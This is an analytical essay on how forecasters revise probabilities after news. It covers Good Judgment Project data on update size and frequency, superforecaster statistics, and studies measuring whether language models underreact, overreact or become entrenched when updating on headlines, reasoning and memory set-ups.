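Suppose a tabloid prints a photograph of the finance minister leaving a meeting in tears. Ministers who stay in office have bad days too, so the likelihood ratio might be 1.2. A week later, the government's official gazette announces on an inside page that her deputy may sign the ministry's contracts from 1 March. Governments rarely do this unless a minister is going, so the ratio might be 20. For each item on its own, a forecaster who starts at 20% would end up here:

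| | Bayes' rule | Formula from the card experiment | Treating both items as a ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 23% | 24% | 43% |
| Gazette notice | 83% | 65% | 43% |

The last column shows a forecaster who ignores informativeness completely. The formula describes people who partly allow for it, and gives a much larger error for the notice than for the photograph. But the formula leaves out vividness. If the picture's drama makes it seem more informative than a card of the same strength, the true reaction would be between 24% and 43%, or higher.

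Small overreactions also add up, because weak stories are common. Ten independent stories, each as informative as the photograph, should take the forecaster from 20% to 61%. Someone who applied the formula to each in turn would reach 74%. That figure may overstate the problem, because participants who saw several cards at once reacted less than they did to a single card of the same total strength.

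Telling people to react less to the news would therefore improve their forecasts after the photograph but worsen them after the gazette notice. A forecaster needs to ask how often each item would appear if the minister were staying, which is quite often for the photograph and hardly ever for the notice.

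## How often and how far accurate forecasters update

Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament on world events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and recorded every probability they entered. Some volunteers were consistently more accurate than others, and their records show how good forecasters revise their beliefs when nobody tells them how strong the evidence in a news report is.

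Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, used these records to study how often people updated, how far they moved each time, and how often they entered the same probability again (a restatement). Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that the finance minister will leave at 20%, restates it a week later, raises it to 43% after the rumour and lowers it to 27% after the denial. That forecaster has an update frequency of 3, an average update size of just under 20 points, and one restatement in four entries.

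### Predicting accuracy from habits

The main sample was 515 people who had each updated on at least ten questions. They worked alone, without seeing one another's forecasts, on 481 questions that typically stayed open for 81 days. On average, they made 2.0 forecasts per question, an initial forecast and one update, and each update changed the forecast by 20 points.

At the end of each season, the project named the most accurate 2% of forecasters *superforecasters* and put them in teams. The 175 superforecasters averaged 5.1 forecasts per question and 11 points per update. Their updates were smaller than the main sample's, but they moved more in total: about four updates per question added up to about 45 points, compared with 20 for the main sample.

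Atanasov and colleagues randomly split each person's questions in half, measured updating habits on one half and accuracy on the other, and repeated this with 50 different splits. They used separate questions because nearly everyone makes a large update and gets a bad score when a question ends in an upset, which would make large updates look like a sign of poor forecasting even if they were not. The habits were very stable, with a correlation between the two halves of 0.98 for update frequency and 0.79 for update size, compared with 0.75 for accuracy. An employer could therefore learn something about a new analyst's skill from these habits before any of the analyst's questions had resolved.

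The researchers also divided the sample at the median of each habit:

| Updates | Forecasters | Brier score (0 to 2) | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, frequent | 164 | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |
| Large, frequent | 93 | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small, infrequent | 94 | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large, infrequent | 164 | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |

*"Small" means an average update below 19 points, and "frequent" means more than 1.6 forecasts per question. Higher discrimination is better.*

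The Brier scores here can be as high as 2 because the formula adds the squared error on "yes" to the squared error on "no". Halving them converts them to the scale used so far, giving roughly 0.15 for the best group and 0.22 for the worst.

Forecasters who only updated often, or only made small updates, had a modest advantage, and those who did both had a much larger one. Discrimination, which measures how well forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't, accounts for about 85% of the gap between the best and worst groups, and calibration accounts for the rest.

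Update size and frequency mattered about equally in a statistical model that included all three habits. The model predicts a score of 0.33 for someone who averages 10 points per update and 0.39 for someone who averages 31. It predicts the same difference between someone who makes 2.8 forecasts per question and someone who makes 1.1.

### What the habits signify

Small updates were mostly a sign of a good first forecast. They were nearly three times as strongly linked to the accuracy of first forecasts as to the accuracy of last ones, and the link disappeared in the final third of the time a question was open. Forecasters who start close to the right answer have less to correct. If the minister stays, a forecaster who first gave a 20% chance of leaving has to come down 20 points, while one who began at 60% has to come down 60.

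Philip Tetlock, who led the project, and Dan Gardner described the superforecasters in their book *Superforecasting* (2015). According to *Why are some experts good at making predictions* (2016), a reader's notes on the book, superforecasters would have won without updating at all, because their first forecasts were already 50% more accurate than other people's. Hard work could still be the explanation, according to the notes, because superforecasters also spend a long time researching their first forecast.

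Update frequency showed the opposite pattern. It had no link with the accuracy of first forecasts but was the best predictor of the accuracy of last ones. Timing must explain some of this, since someone who forecasts five times usually makes the last one closer to the deadline, when less remains uncertain. But the advantage of frequent updaters also grew when Atanasov and colleagues scored the first, middle and last third of each question separately, so timing is unlikely to explain it all.

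Forecasters who updated often also differed somewhat from those who made small updates. Frequent updaters logged in more, clicked on more links to news stories, knew more about politics beforehand and scored higher on a test of open-mindedness. Those who made small updates did better on tests of abstract reasoning, but clicked on no more news stories than others. The researchers suggest that update frequency reflects how much information people take in, and update size reflects how well they process it.

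Restating a forecast was associated with slightly worse accuracy, but the evidence for this is the weakest of the three. The plain correlation was close to zero. The link appeared only after the researchers controlled for update frequency, because people who updated often also restated often. When they also controlled for intelligence and political knowledge, the link became too small to distinguish from chance.

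Restating a forecast can be a mistake even when there is no news. If the minister might leave on any day, a forecaster who started at 20% should lower the forecast to about 7% after 60 quiet days rather than re-enter 20%. There is little evidence that such mistakes explain the result. Although 92% of the tournament's questions depended on timing, restating was no more harmful on questions where a deadline passed without the event.

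### Why "make small updates" is poor advice

Atanasov and colleagues used a simulation to test whether, if accurate forecasters make small updates, everyone else should shrink theirs. They kept each person's actual first forecast on a question, made every later update up to 30% smaller or larger, and scored the resulting final forecast.

If the forecaster who went from 20% to 43% to 27% had made updates 30% smaller, the forecasts would have been 20%, 36% and 25%. With updates 30% larger, they would have been 20%, 50% and 29%.

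Shrinking everyone's updates made the average Brier score up to 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20–30% improved it by only 0.3%. Even people who already made small updates would have improved their scores by 0.7% with larger ones. About 65% of participants would have done better with larger updates and 25% with smaller ones. No change the researchers tried would have helped the remaining 10%. For the median person, the best change was to make updates 10% larger, for example 22 points instead of 20.

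These gains are tiny compared with the differences between forecasters. Small updaters' last forecasts scored 0.22 on average, compared with 0.29 for large updaters (lower is better). An organisation would therefore gain far more by choosing forecasters who make small updates than by adjusting its current forecasters' updates.

A rule such as "never move more than 10 points" would be a mistake for forecasters and language models. Good forecasters make small updates because their accurate first forecasts make large ones unnecessary, and the rule would not make anyone's first forecast more accurate. Under the rule, a forecaster who had wrongly started the minister question at 60% would need several updates to correct the error and would get worse scores in the meantime.

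### Moving too little and too much

The simulation suggests that forecasters slightly underreacted. But Atanasov and colleagues also found excess movement in the same people's forecasts, meaning that the squared changes exceeded the uncertainty they removed. The excess averaged 0.074 per question for people who made large updates and 0.006 for those who made small ones.

Both results can be true because they measure different things. The simulation multiplies every update by the same factor and scores only the last forecast. This multiplies the total change from first to last by that factor, so the forecasts in between don't affect the score unless a simulated forecast hits 0% or 100%. If a forecaster jumps from 20% to 60% on the rumour, then falls to 10% before the deadline, and the minister stays, updates 30% larger would make the last forecast 7%. That scores better than 10%, so by the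 simulation's measure this person updated too little. But the movement on this question is 0.42, well above the initial uncertainty of 0.16. The overreaction to the rumour doesn't affect the simulation's result because the forecaster reversed it before the deadline.

People can even show excess movement without overreacting. Suppose a forecaster starts at 90% on a set of questions where the event happens half the time, and later lowers each forecast to 70%. These updates are too small, since the right forecast was 50%. But a forecast of 90% has an uncertainty of only 0.09, while the forecaster's movement averages 0.33, most of it in the final jump from 70% to the outcome. The excess movement in this test is a sign that the first forecast was overconfident.

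Much of the excess probably came from people who started out too confident and seldom corrected themselves, rather than from people who jumped at every headline. Infrequent updaters had an average excess of 0.044, compared with 0.024 for frequent ones. The poor calibration of the group that made large, infrequent updates also fits this explanation.

The apparent underreaction may be to the passage of time rather than to news. In 73% of the questions, timing mattered and the status quo held. Forecasts on such questions should usually fall as the deadline approaches. If people lower their forecasts too slowly, enlarging their updates would bring the last forecast closer to zero and improve the score, even if they had weighed every news report correctly. The simulation can't be used to distinguish this error from underreaction to news.

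Atanasov and colleagues conclude that underreaction was the larger threat to accuracy. That is reasonable for last forecasts, but the test of movement does not support telling people to react more strongly to each story.

### What an hour of training changed

The project assigned about half its forecasters at random to a training course that took roughly an hour. It covered how to find base rates, combine conflicting sources and update on new information. In each of the four seasons, the trained forecasters were about 8–10% more accurate than the others.

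Trained forecasters also made updates that were 12% smaller, averaging 19 points instead of 22. They made 15% more forecasts per question, 2.2 instead of 1.9, though a difference that large could plausibly arise by chance (p = 0.075). The researchers reported both changes in Scientific American without this caveat. The course gave no general advice to make small updates, so people were not simply following an instruction.

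Atanasov and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of training's effect on accuracy came through changes in how forecasters updated. Smaller updates accounted for an estimated 29% of the effect (95% confidence interval 9% to 55%). More frequent updates accounted for an estimated 17%, but the interval ran from −2% to 35%, so the true share could be zero. Restatements accounted for almost none of the effect.

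The paper goes further, stating that training caused smaller updates, "which in turn boosted accuracy". The experiment can't establish this, because the researchers randomised who received training but not how far people moved their forecasts. If learning about base rates gave people better first forecasts, that would have raised their accuracy and also left them less to correct. In the mediation analysis, the benefit of the better start would then appear to come from the smaller updates. The researchers themselves suggest base rates as one explanation.

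When the simulation shrank updates but left first forecasts alone, accuracy got worse. Training therefore seems to have helped through something that made large updates unnecessary, most likely a better starting estimate. For the minister question, that would mean looking up how often finance ministers leave within three months before reading any rumours.

### Where the 3.5-point figure comes from

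The 3.5 points often quoted as the size of a superforecaster's average update is poor evidence of that average. It is less than a third of the 11 points that Atanasov and colleagues measured. The figure appears in Tetlock and Gardner's book. Online notes on the book, also called *SuperForecasting*, place it in chapter 7 and give it only as an example of a small change ("e.g. 3.5%"), which could describe a single forecaster or a single question.

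A later study, *Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021), did produce an average close to 3.5. It compared forecasts on 108 questions that Good Judgment Inc, the project's commercial successor, had posted over six years both to its professional superforecasters and on a public website.

| Forecasters | Forecasts per question | Average change per update |
|---|---|---|
| Main sample, 2011–2015 | 2.0 | 20 points |
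| Superforecasters, 2011–2015 | 5.1 | 11 points |
| Public website, later study | 2.8 | 5.9 points |
| Superforecasters, later study | almost 11 | 3.6 points |

Superforecasters made more forecasts in the later study mostly because its questions stayed open longer, for an average of 214 days compared with 110 in the earlier study. In both studies they made about one forecast every three weeks, so the higher number does not necessarily mean they became more cautious.

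The drop in update size is harder to explain. Skill can't be the main reason, because ordinary forecasters' updates shrank by a similar factor, from 20 points to 5.9. The two studies may have counted restated forecasts differently, since Atanasov and colleagues left them out and Karvetski does not specify whether they count as updates of zero. Questions with several possible answers could also lower the average. If a forecaster moves 10 points from one of five answers to another, the change averaged over all five is 4 points.

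The comparison within each study is more reliable than any single figure. Superforecasters' updates were 55% as large as other people's in the first study and 61% as large in the second. Neither 3.5 nor 11 can serve as a target for a language model's update size, since both depend on the questions and the counting rule.

Superforecasters' advantage comes from more than having newer information. Karvetski's study compared forecasts that superforecasters and the public made on the same question on the same day, so both groups could have read the same news. Superforecasters were still more accurate, with an average score of 0.166 against 0.259 for the public, on the scale that runs to 2.

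Superforecasters also agreed with one another more closely than members of the public did. When several people from a group forecast the same question on the same day, their answers had a standard deviation of 4.6 points among superforecasters and 10.2 points among the public. If each superforecaster's own answers also vary less from day to day, their updates would be smaller even if they reacted to news the same way as the public.

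Karvetski's paper is a weaker test than the original. It comes from a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, and it compares an elite group with anyone who chose to sign up. It confirms that superforecasters update more often and by smaller amounts, but it did not test whether a person's updating habits predict their accuracy on other questions.

### Slow questions and willing volunteers

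The tournament's volunteers chose which questions to answer and when to return to them. They received gift certificates for taking part but no extra money for accuracy, so frequent updating partly shows who was paying attention. The scoring rules strengthened this link by carrying each forecast forward until the person changed it. A developer can set a language model to make a new forecast every hour, so frequent updates would not indicate how well informed the model is.

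Atanasov and colleagues suggest that the benefit of each extra update shrinks, and may even reverse, as people update more often. Among superforecasters, the link between update frequency and accuracy was about a third weaker than in the main sample and was not statistically significant, though this could be due to chance because the superforecaster sample was only a third as large. The average person in the main sample updated once in about three months, so they could improve a great deal by updating more often before the benefit ran out. The link between small updates and accuracy was just as strong among superforecasters as in the main sample.

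Most of the questions concerned slow political and economic developments, where evidence tends to arrive in small pieces. The researchers warn that their results may not apply where single events completely change the outlook, as in professional sport or clinical drug trials. They are less concerned about this for politics, because the tournament also covered upheavals such as the Arab Spring and the Greek financial crisis.

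Their figures give some reason for doubt. They separately analysed questions that had ended in a change, had no status quo or did not depend on timing. On these, the link between small updates and accuracy was only about a third as strong as on the rest, and it could have been due to chance. The comparison is imprecise because only 165 people had answered enough of these questions to be included. But breaking news is often about this kind of change. If a forecaster gives a finance minister a 20% chance of resigning and she then announces her resignation on television, the forecast should rise to nearly 100% at once. Raising it in 11-point steps would leave it much too low for most of the way.

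## How language models respond to a new headline

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human ones. In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest, people and machines forecast a new batch of topical questions each week (Metaculus, 2026). Humans took the top two places in spring 2026 and a system from Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that by 20 August a bot led the summer Cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places. AI systems finished the summer Cup first and second, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

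Metaculus also pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck. In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20 points. The choice of bots matters a great deal, since a team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points.

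The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion using other questions, though the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that databases can settle some of the questions meant to be about real-world events, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

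None of these scores isolates how a model responds to a headline, because a forecasting system has other components besides the language model. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, most research favours combining several forecasts, and a simple statistical correction of the final numbers improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. A system built this way could be accurate even if its model misjudges individual reports. The experiments that measure updating mostly used models much smaller or older than the ones now winning contests, so their results can't be assumed to apply to current winners.

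### Comparing a model's change with the crowd's

Yuan and colleagues built a test called EvolveCast to measure how a model's forecast changes after a headline. They took 203 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, each with at least 100 individual forecasts, and treated every substantial new comment under a question as a sign that news might have arrived. For each comment, they searched Google for articles from the preceding week and kept the one whose text most resembled the comment. This produced 1,613 question-headline pairs.

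Each model answered every question twice. One prompt gave the day the question opened as today's date and included no news. The other used the article's date and included the headline. Both times, the model rated the event's likelihood from 1 ("extremely unlikely") to 10 ("almost certain"), without seeing its other rating. The researchers converted the ratings to probabilities and compared the difference between them with the change in the crowd's forecast between the same two dates.

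The models had only 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Three were reasoning models, which DeepSeek had trained to think step by step before answering, and three were ordinary counterparts from the same families.

| Model | Ordinary version, one headline | Reasoning version, one headline | Reasoning version, all headlines so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 24% | 25% | 26% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 26% | 35% | 32% |
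| Llama, 8 billion | 22% | 34% | 30% |

*Share of cases in which the model's forecast and the crowd's both rose, both fell or both stayed still.*

Picking "up", "down" or "still" at random would agree with the crowd a third of the time, so the best of these results is barely better than guessing and most are worse. A model's change also typically differed from the crowd's by 15 or 16 points, and the models' forecasts were on average further from the crowd's after the headline than before it.

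The two larger models did worse when given every headline since the question opened. They became more likely to change their forecasts when the crowd's forecast had stayed the same.

The models did much better when Yuan and colleagues asked only whether the headline should move the forecast up, down or not at all. The Llama reasoning model's agreement with the crowd rose from 34% to nearly 49%. The researchers conclude that the headlines contained useful information and that the models failed to turn it into numbers. That is plausible, but the two larger models mostly answered "still", meaning no change. A model that always gave that answer, without reading any news, would agree with the crowd whenever the crowd's forecast hadn't moved, and the researchers do not compare 49% with that score.

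The models also did no better when the prompt included the crowd's current forecast, even though they could have copied it. This suggests they had trouble producing sensible numbers however well they interpreted the news.

### Is the crowd's change the right standard?

EvolveCast compares a model's response to one headline with the total change in the crowd's forecast since the question opened. Suppose the question about the finance minister opens on 1 January and the headline dates from 1 March. A dozen reports might have moved the crowd from 20% to 60% in that time. A model that reads only the last report and moves from 20% to 30% may have weighed it correctly, but it will look far too cautious. The runs with all the headlines reduce this problem, but they include only articles that the search matched with a comment.

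The rating scale also makes models look more cautious. Any change in the crowd's forecast counts as a move, but a model can move only in steps of about ten points. If a headline justifies going from 20% to 23%, the model can only stay at 2 or jump to 3. Staying at 2 is closer to the right answer, but it counts as disagreeing with the crowd.

Yuan and colleagues adjusted the crowd's numbers with a formula that leaves 50% unchanged but turns 90% into 70% and 100% into 73%, and they did not adjust the models' ratings. A model that matched the crowd's original rise from 50% to 90% would therefore seem to have moved twice as far as the crowd. This makes models look too reactive, so it can't explain why they appeared too cautious. The paper also defines the crowd's figure as the probability given to the correct outcome, whereas the models forecast the probability of "yes". Unless the researchers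 converted one to the other, a crowd that sensibly moved towards "no" on a question that ended in "no" would count as moving up.

The match between news and questions is also uncertain. The researchers checked 20 pairs by hand and judged 18 of the articles relevant. With so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 70% to 99%, and even a relevant article may not have changed anyone's forecast. Model answers in the wrong format received the lowest possible score, so some apparent failures to update were failures to follow instructions.

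EvolveCast is good evidence that these small models stated poor probabilities after reading headlines, but weak evidence that they react too little to news. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, models of about the same size reacted too strongly when they had articles to read.

### Reasoning without new evidence

After reading a headline, an assistant may reason at length before it answers, and its probability can change during that reasoning without any further news. He and colleagues used the slope from the martingale test to check whether such changes are predictable. A positive slope is a sign of entrenchment, in which beliefs move further in the direction they already lean.

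The study tested six models on three kinds of problem. The models forecast events from Metaculus and the betting site Polymarket, judged contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decided whether a conference should accept a scientific paper, given its abstract and reviews. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. In some runs, the models received no special instruction. In others, they were instructed either to consider that they might be wrong or to argue only for their existing belief.

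The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 step-by-step set-ups. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for ChangeMyView. These figures are for a single step of reasoning, so the effect can build up over several steps. If the slope stayed the same for five steps, two answers that started at 40% and 60% would end 24 points apart in forecasting and 33 points apart on ChangeMyView.

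| Model, forecasting step by step | No instruction | "You may be wrong" | "Argue only for your belief" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.002 | +0.016 | +0.090 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.021 | +0.012 | +0.045 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.034 | +0.035 | +0.076 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.076 | +0.007 | +0.034 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +0.035 | +0.013 | +0.074 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.018 | +0.028 | +0.052 |

*The column headings paraphrase the instructions.*

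In forecasting, the one-sided instruction doubled the average slope, from 0.031 to 0.062. The instruction to be self-critical cut the average to 0.018, but raised the slope for three of the six models. Across all three kinds of problem, the self-critical instruction's effect was too small to distinguish from chance. The only three negative slopes came from telling models to stick to their beliefs about papers, which should have produced positive slopes.

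Debate mostly removed the pattern in forecasting. Twelve of the 18 slopes were slightly negative, and none differed significantly from zero.

These probabilities came from a separate model, GPT-4o, which read the reasoning and assigned one after each step. Its instructions were to give its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer", so the scores measure how convincing GPT-4o found the argument up to that point. If a model were 80% confident from the start and set out its reasons one at a time, GPT-4o's scores might rise from 55% to 80%, and the slope would show entrenchment even though the model's confidence had stayed the same.

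He and colleagues checked the judge against three other models and two people, and found correlations of 0.72 to 0.88. This shows that different readers draw similar conclusions from the same text. It doesn't show whether the model that wrote the text would have given the same numbers.

Set-ups with slopes further from zero also tended to have worse Brier scores. For step-by-step forecasting, a slope of zero went with a Brier score slightly below 0.25, the score from always answering 50%, and a slope of 0.04 went with a score worse than 0.25. This correlation doesn't show that removing entrenchment would improve forecasts by as much, though the study describes the link as causal. An instruction to ignore every counterargument could raise the slope and also harm accuracy in several other ways.

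The researchers say they tested reasoning, not the arrival of outside evidence. The prompt contained all the reviews of a paper before the model began, and a copy of the same model supplied the arguments in a debate. The results are therefore most useful for understanding what happens between reading a headline and answering. A model that favours "she will resign" after reading the rumour may favour it more strongly by the time it finishes reasoning.

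### Bigger models and longer conversations

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* tests whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other, which requires no judge or crowd. In one example, a person's favourite author might be William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the person prefers "social observers". The researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each name before the evidence, to the evidence given each name, and to each name after the evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the first two determine the third.

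They did this for 6,460 combinations and compared the change the model made with the change Bayes' rule required. Both changes are measured on a logarithmic scale, and a slope of 1 means the model's updates are the right size.

| Model | Parameters | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 billion | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| GPT-2 | 1.6 billion | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 billion | 0.66 | 0.38 |
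| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 billion | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 billion | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Larger models were more consistent, but every model updated too little. Suppose a model puts the chance that a minister is leaving at 20%, and a rumour is, by the model's own estimate, three times as likely if the minister is leaving. The model should move to 43%, but at the best slope in the table it would move to only about 30%. Some of this shortfall may be a statistical artefact, because random error in the required change flattens the slope even if the model updates correctly. The researchers found smaller slopes where the model assigned a low probability to the evidence phrase itself, but they do not settle on a cause.

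This test also doesn't measure whether a model's beliefs are correct. A model that wrongly treats gossip columns as infallible would score perfectly if it updated in line with that assumption. All the models tested were raw text predictors, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

The author example involves a single piece of evidence, but a breaking story can bring dozens. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) applied the same measure to games in which evidence builds up. In one game, the model plays repeated rounds against an opponent of one of two types. Each type chooses its moves with known probabilities, so the likelihood ratio of every move can be calculated exactly. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B.

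The researchers asked the models to state their beliefs in words. They also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the opponent's type from the numbers inside the model just before it chose a move. In the early rounds, the probe's estimates followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the stated beliefs did, but both then deteriorated. The probe's correlation with Bayes' rule fell to less than half its initial value by the tenth round. In poker and in a word game with a hidden impostor, it fell that far by the third turn. For Llama, the probe's updates started at about the right size and became too small.

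Part of this decline could come from beliefs approaching certainty. A likelihood ratio of 3 moves a forecaster at 97% only to 99%, and a model that rounds its answers would show no change. The gap between the probe and the stated beliefs also needs careful interpretation, because the researchers trained the probe on the correct answers. Still, the numbers inside the model evidently contained information about the opponent that the model did not use in its stated probabilities. That fits EvolveCast's finding that models judged the direction of a change better than its size.

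### Overreacting to experimental results

Akke and colleagues found the opposite error in much newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked each model to find the best recipe for a chemical or biological problem. One reaction had 1,728 possible combinations of ingredients and conditions. In each of ten rounds, the model chose five combinations to try and then saw the results.

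A judge model read each model's reasoning in every round and estimated the probability that model assigned to each option, such as a particular solvent, being in the best recipe. The researchers also inferred beliefs from the recipes each model chose to test. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.76, and both showed overreaction. After the correction for random error, all five models still overreacted on every dataset the researchers could analyse this way.

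The models' beliefs shifted about three times as much after the first results as after later ones. Akke and colleagues take this to mean that the first data overwrote most of the models' beliefs from training.

The models also overreacted when the researchers replaced the chemical names with unrelated words such as "birch" and "Lamborghini", so the error did not require detailed knowledge of chemistry.

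### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What the model responds to | How researchers read its belief | Does it see its earlier belief? | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | One headline | Rating from 1 to 10 | No | Moves too little, compared with the crowd |
| He and colleagues | Its own reasoning | Judge model | Yes, in its earlier steps | Moves towards its existing view |
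| *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* | One phrase | Probabilities of words | No | Moves too little |
| Sobotka and colleagues | An opponent's moves | Stated answers and a probe | It sees past moves, not past estimates | Moves too little in later rounds |
| Akke and colleagues | Experimental results | Judge model and choices | It sees past choices and results | Moves too far |

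The conflict between entrenchment and overreaction is the easiest to narrow down. Both Akke and colleagues and He and colleagues used judge models, so relying on a judge can't by itself explain why they got opposite results. Random error can't explain it either, because Akke and colleagues corrected for it and it can't produce entrenchment.

One group of models received new data, while the other had only its own arguments. Akke and colleagues favour this explanation, and it makes sense. A model with nothing new to consider can only elaborate on its existing view, while a model given new results may treat them as the only evidence that matters. However, the models and tasks also differed.

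Breaking news combines the two situations. An assistant could overreact to a rumour when it first reads it, then become even more confident as it reasons, so that the errors add up instead of cancelling. This is a guess, because none of these studies tested a headline followed by a long stretch of reasoning.

The strength of the evidence probably matters too. A handful of results is weak evidence about which of 1,728 recipes is best, and people tend to overreact to evidence that weak. Akke and colleagues cite card-drawing experiments in which language models did the same. EvolveCast does not measure how strong the evidence in each headline was. If its headlines ranged from trivial to decisive, the models could have overreacted to some and underreacted to others, and the averages would not show either.

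In EvolveCast and in the test with Shakespeare and Austen, the researchers took the "before" and "after" readings in separate runs. The model could not see its earlier answer, so a tendency to stick to that answer cannot explain why it revised its belief too little. An assistant that rereads its own notes can see its earlier beliefs, which makes it more like a model continuing its own argument.

Separate runs have a weakness too, since some of the difference between two answers is random variation and not a response to the news.

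### Causes that researchers have tested

Researchers have tested few of the proposed causes in experiments. Yuan and colleagues showed that the form of the question affects how closely a model agrees with the crowd. Experiments by He and colleagues showed that telling models to argue for one side makes them more entrenched when forecasting. Training a model to reason seems to help, since the reasoning versions in EvolveCast did better than their ordinary counterparts, but that training changes many things at once.

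Akke and colleagues came closest to testing a mechanism. They suspected that models stick too closely to data in the prompt, so they removed the list of past results and let the model learn from them only through a statistical tool. The model then explored more widely, and its choices more closely matched its stated intention to explore. This is good evidence that raw data in the prompt narrows a model's search, but the experiment did not establish that such data also causes the model to overreact when it revises its beliefs.

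One batch of results seemed to override the newer models' prior knowledge. This fits poorly with Yuan and colleagues' conjecture that a model's training outweighs a short news item.

A model's memory for the order of events may also affect how it responds to news. Sobotka and colleagues trained probes to recover an opponent's past moves from Llama's internal numbers, and found that the first and most recent moves were the easiest to recover and those in the middle the hardest. If models handle news in the same way, an assistant following the minister's story might give too much weight to the original rumour and the latest headline, and too little to the denial between them. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same dated reports in different orders. Because the dates would preserve the sequence of events, a forecaster who weighed the reports correctly would reach the same probability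 each time.

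## Carrying a belief through weeks of news

The story about the finance minister could run for weeks. A language model remembers nothing from one run to the next, so a developer who wants an assistant to follow the story has to decide what to show it each morning alongside the day's news. There are four main options:

- nothing, so that the model forecasts afresh each time
- its last probability and the reasons it gave
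- its notes, which it rewrites after each forecast
- every report that has appeared so far

Suppose the model read the newspaper's rumour yesterday and went from 20% to 43% confidence that the minister is leaving. Today it might read that the prime minister has publicly praised her, which halves the odds that she is leaving, or it might read another outlet's copy of the rumour.

| What the model sees | After the praise | After the copy |
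|---|---|---|
| Today's news only | 11% | 43% |
| Today's news and the figure "43%" | 27% | 69% |
| Today's news and notes that name the rumour's source | 27% | 43% |
| Every report so far | 27% | 43% if it recognises the copy, 69% if not |

The right answers are 27% and 43%. A model that starts afresh gets 43% only by luck, because it treats the copy as the first report of the rumour. A model that keeps only a probability has no record of the evidence behind it, so it counts the rumour twice. Notes and rereading can both give the right answer, but notes contain only what the model wrote down, and rereading takes longer every day.

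### One model with five kinds of memory

*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) compared these options on 150 questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, two markets where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract's price serves as the market's probability. The questions opened on 14 September 2026 and closed within two weeks, and the researchers excluded any with a market probability below 10% or above 90%.

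Every two days, their software sent planned searches about each open question to four commercial search services and stored the results. The searches covered the latest news, the source that would settle the question, how often similar events happen, and reasons the likely outcome might not occur. Recording the results live mattered because searches run after an event often return pages that reveal the outcome.

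Once the outcomes were known, the researchers replayed the stored results to language models in their original order. They changed one component at a time (the model, the search service or the memory) and kept everything else the same. They also hid the market's prices and merged near-identical pages.

The memory test used one model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and one search service, Tavily. In the version with notes, the model also saw its last probability and reasons. The notes could hold up to eight dated pieces of evidence, six factors that had mattered, and four remarks on how the model had been updating.

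| What the model saw | Mean update | Size relative to the market's | Same direction as the market | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's results only | 8.4 points | 1.24 | 50% | 0.237 |
| Today's results, last forecast and reasons | 4.9 points | 0.83 | 59% | 0.232 |
| The same, plus notes | 4.5 points | 0.76 | 59% | 0.228 |
| All results so far | 5.9 points | 0.91 | 49% | 0.232 |
| Keyword searches of all results so far | 7.5 points | 1.10 | 46% | 0.241 |

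*The Brier score averages all of a question's forecasts. 144 questions had settled.*

The same model overreacts without memory and underreacts with notes, judging by the size of its updates. A study that tests only one of these set-ups could therefore mistake an effect of the design for a trait of the model. But this doesn't explain every disagreement in the previous section, because the small models in EvolveCast also couldn't see their earlier answers, yet they seemed to update too little.

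Models without memory probably revise their beliefs more partly because they no longer see earlier evidence. At a question's second collection, 71% of the pages from the four services were new, and more than 40% were new at each later collection. A model that saw only the latest results was therefore responding to the loss of old pages as well as to the new ones. Rereading all the pages collected so far fixes this, and it cut the mean update from 8.4 to 5.9 points.

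But rereading did not improve the direction of the updates. Only the versions shown their last forecast moved the same way as the market more than half the time. Halving every update would have left the match at 50%, since it doesn't change an update's direction, so showing the earlier forecast must have removed more noise than signal. This is probably because random differences between separate answers can hide a small response to the news, while a model shown its last forecast of, say, 43% only has to raise or lower that number based on today's reports.

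Tao and colleagues describe the smaller updates with notes as mild underreaction. They may be right, but a ratio of 0.76 isn't enough to show it. Traders had information the model never saw, and a rational forecaster who learns less than the market should also revise their forecast less.

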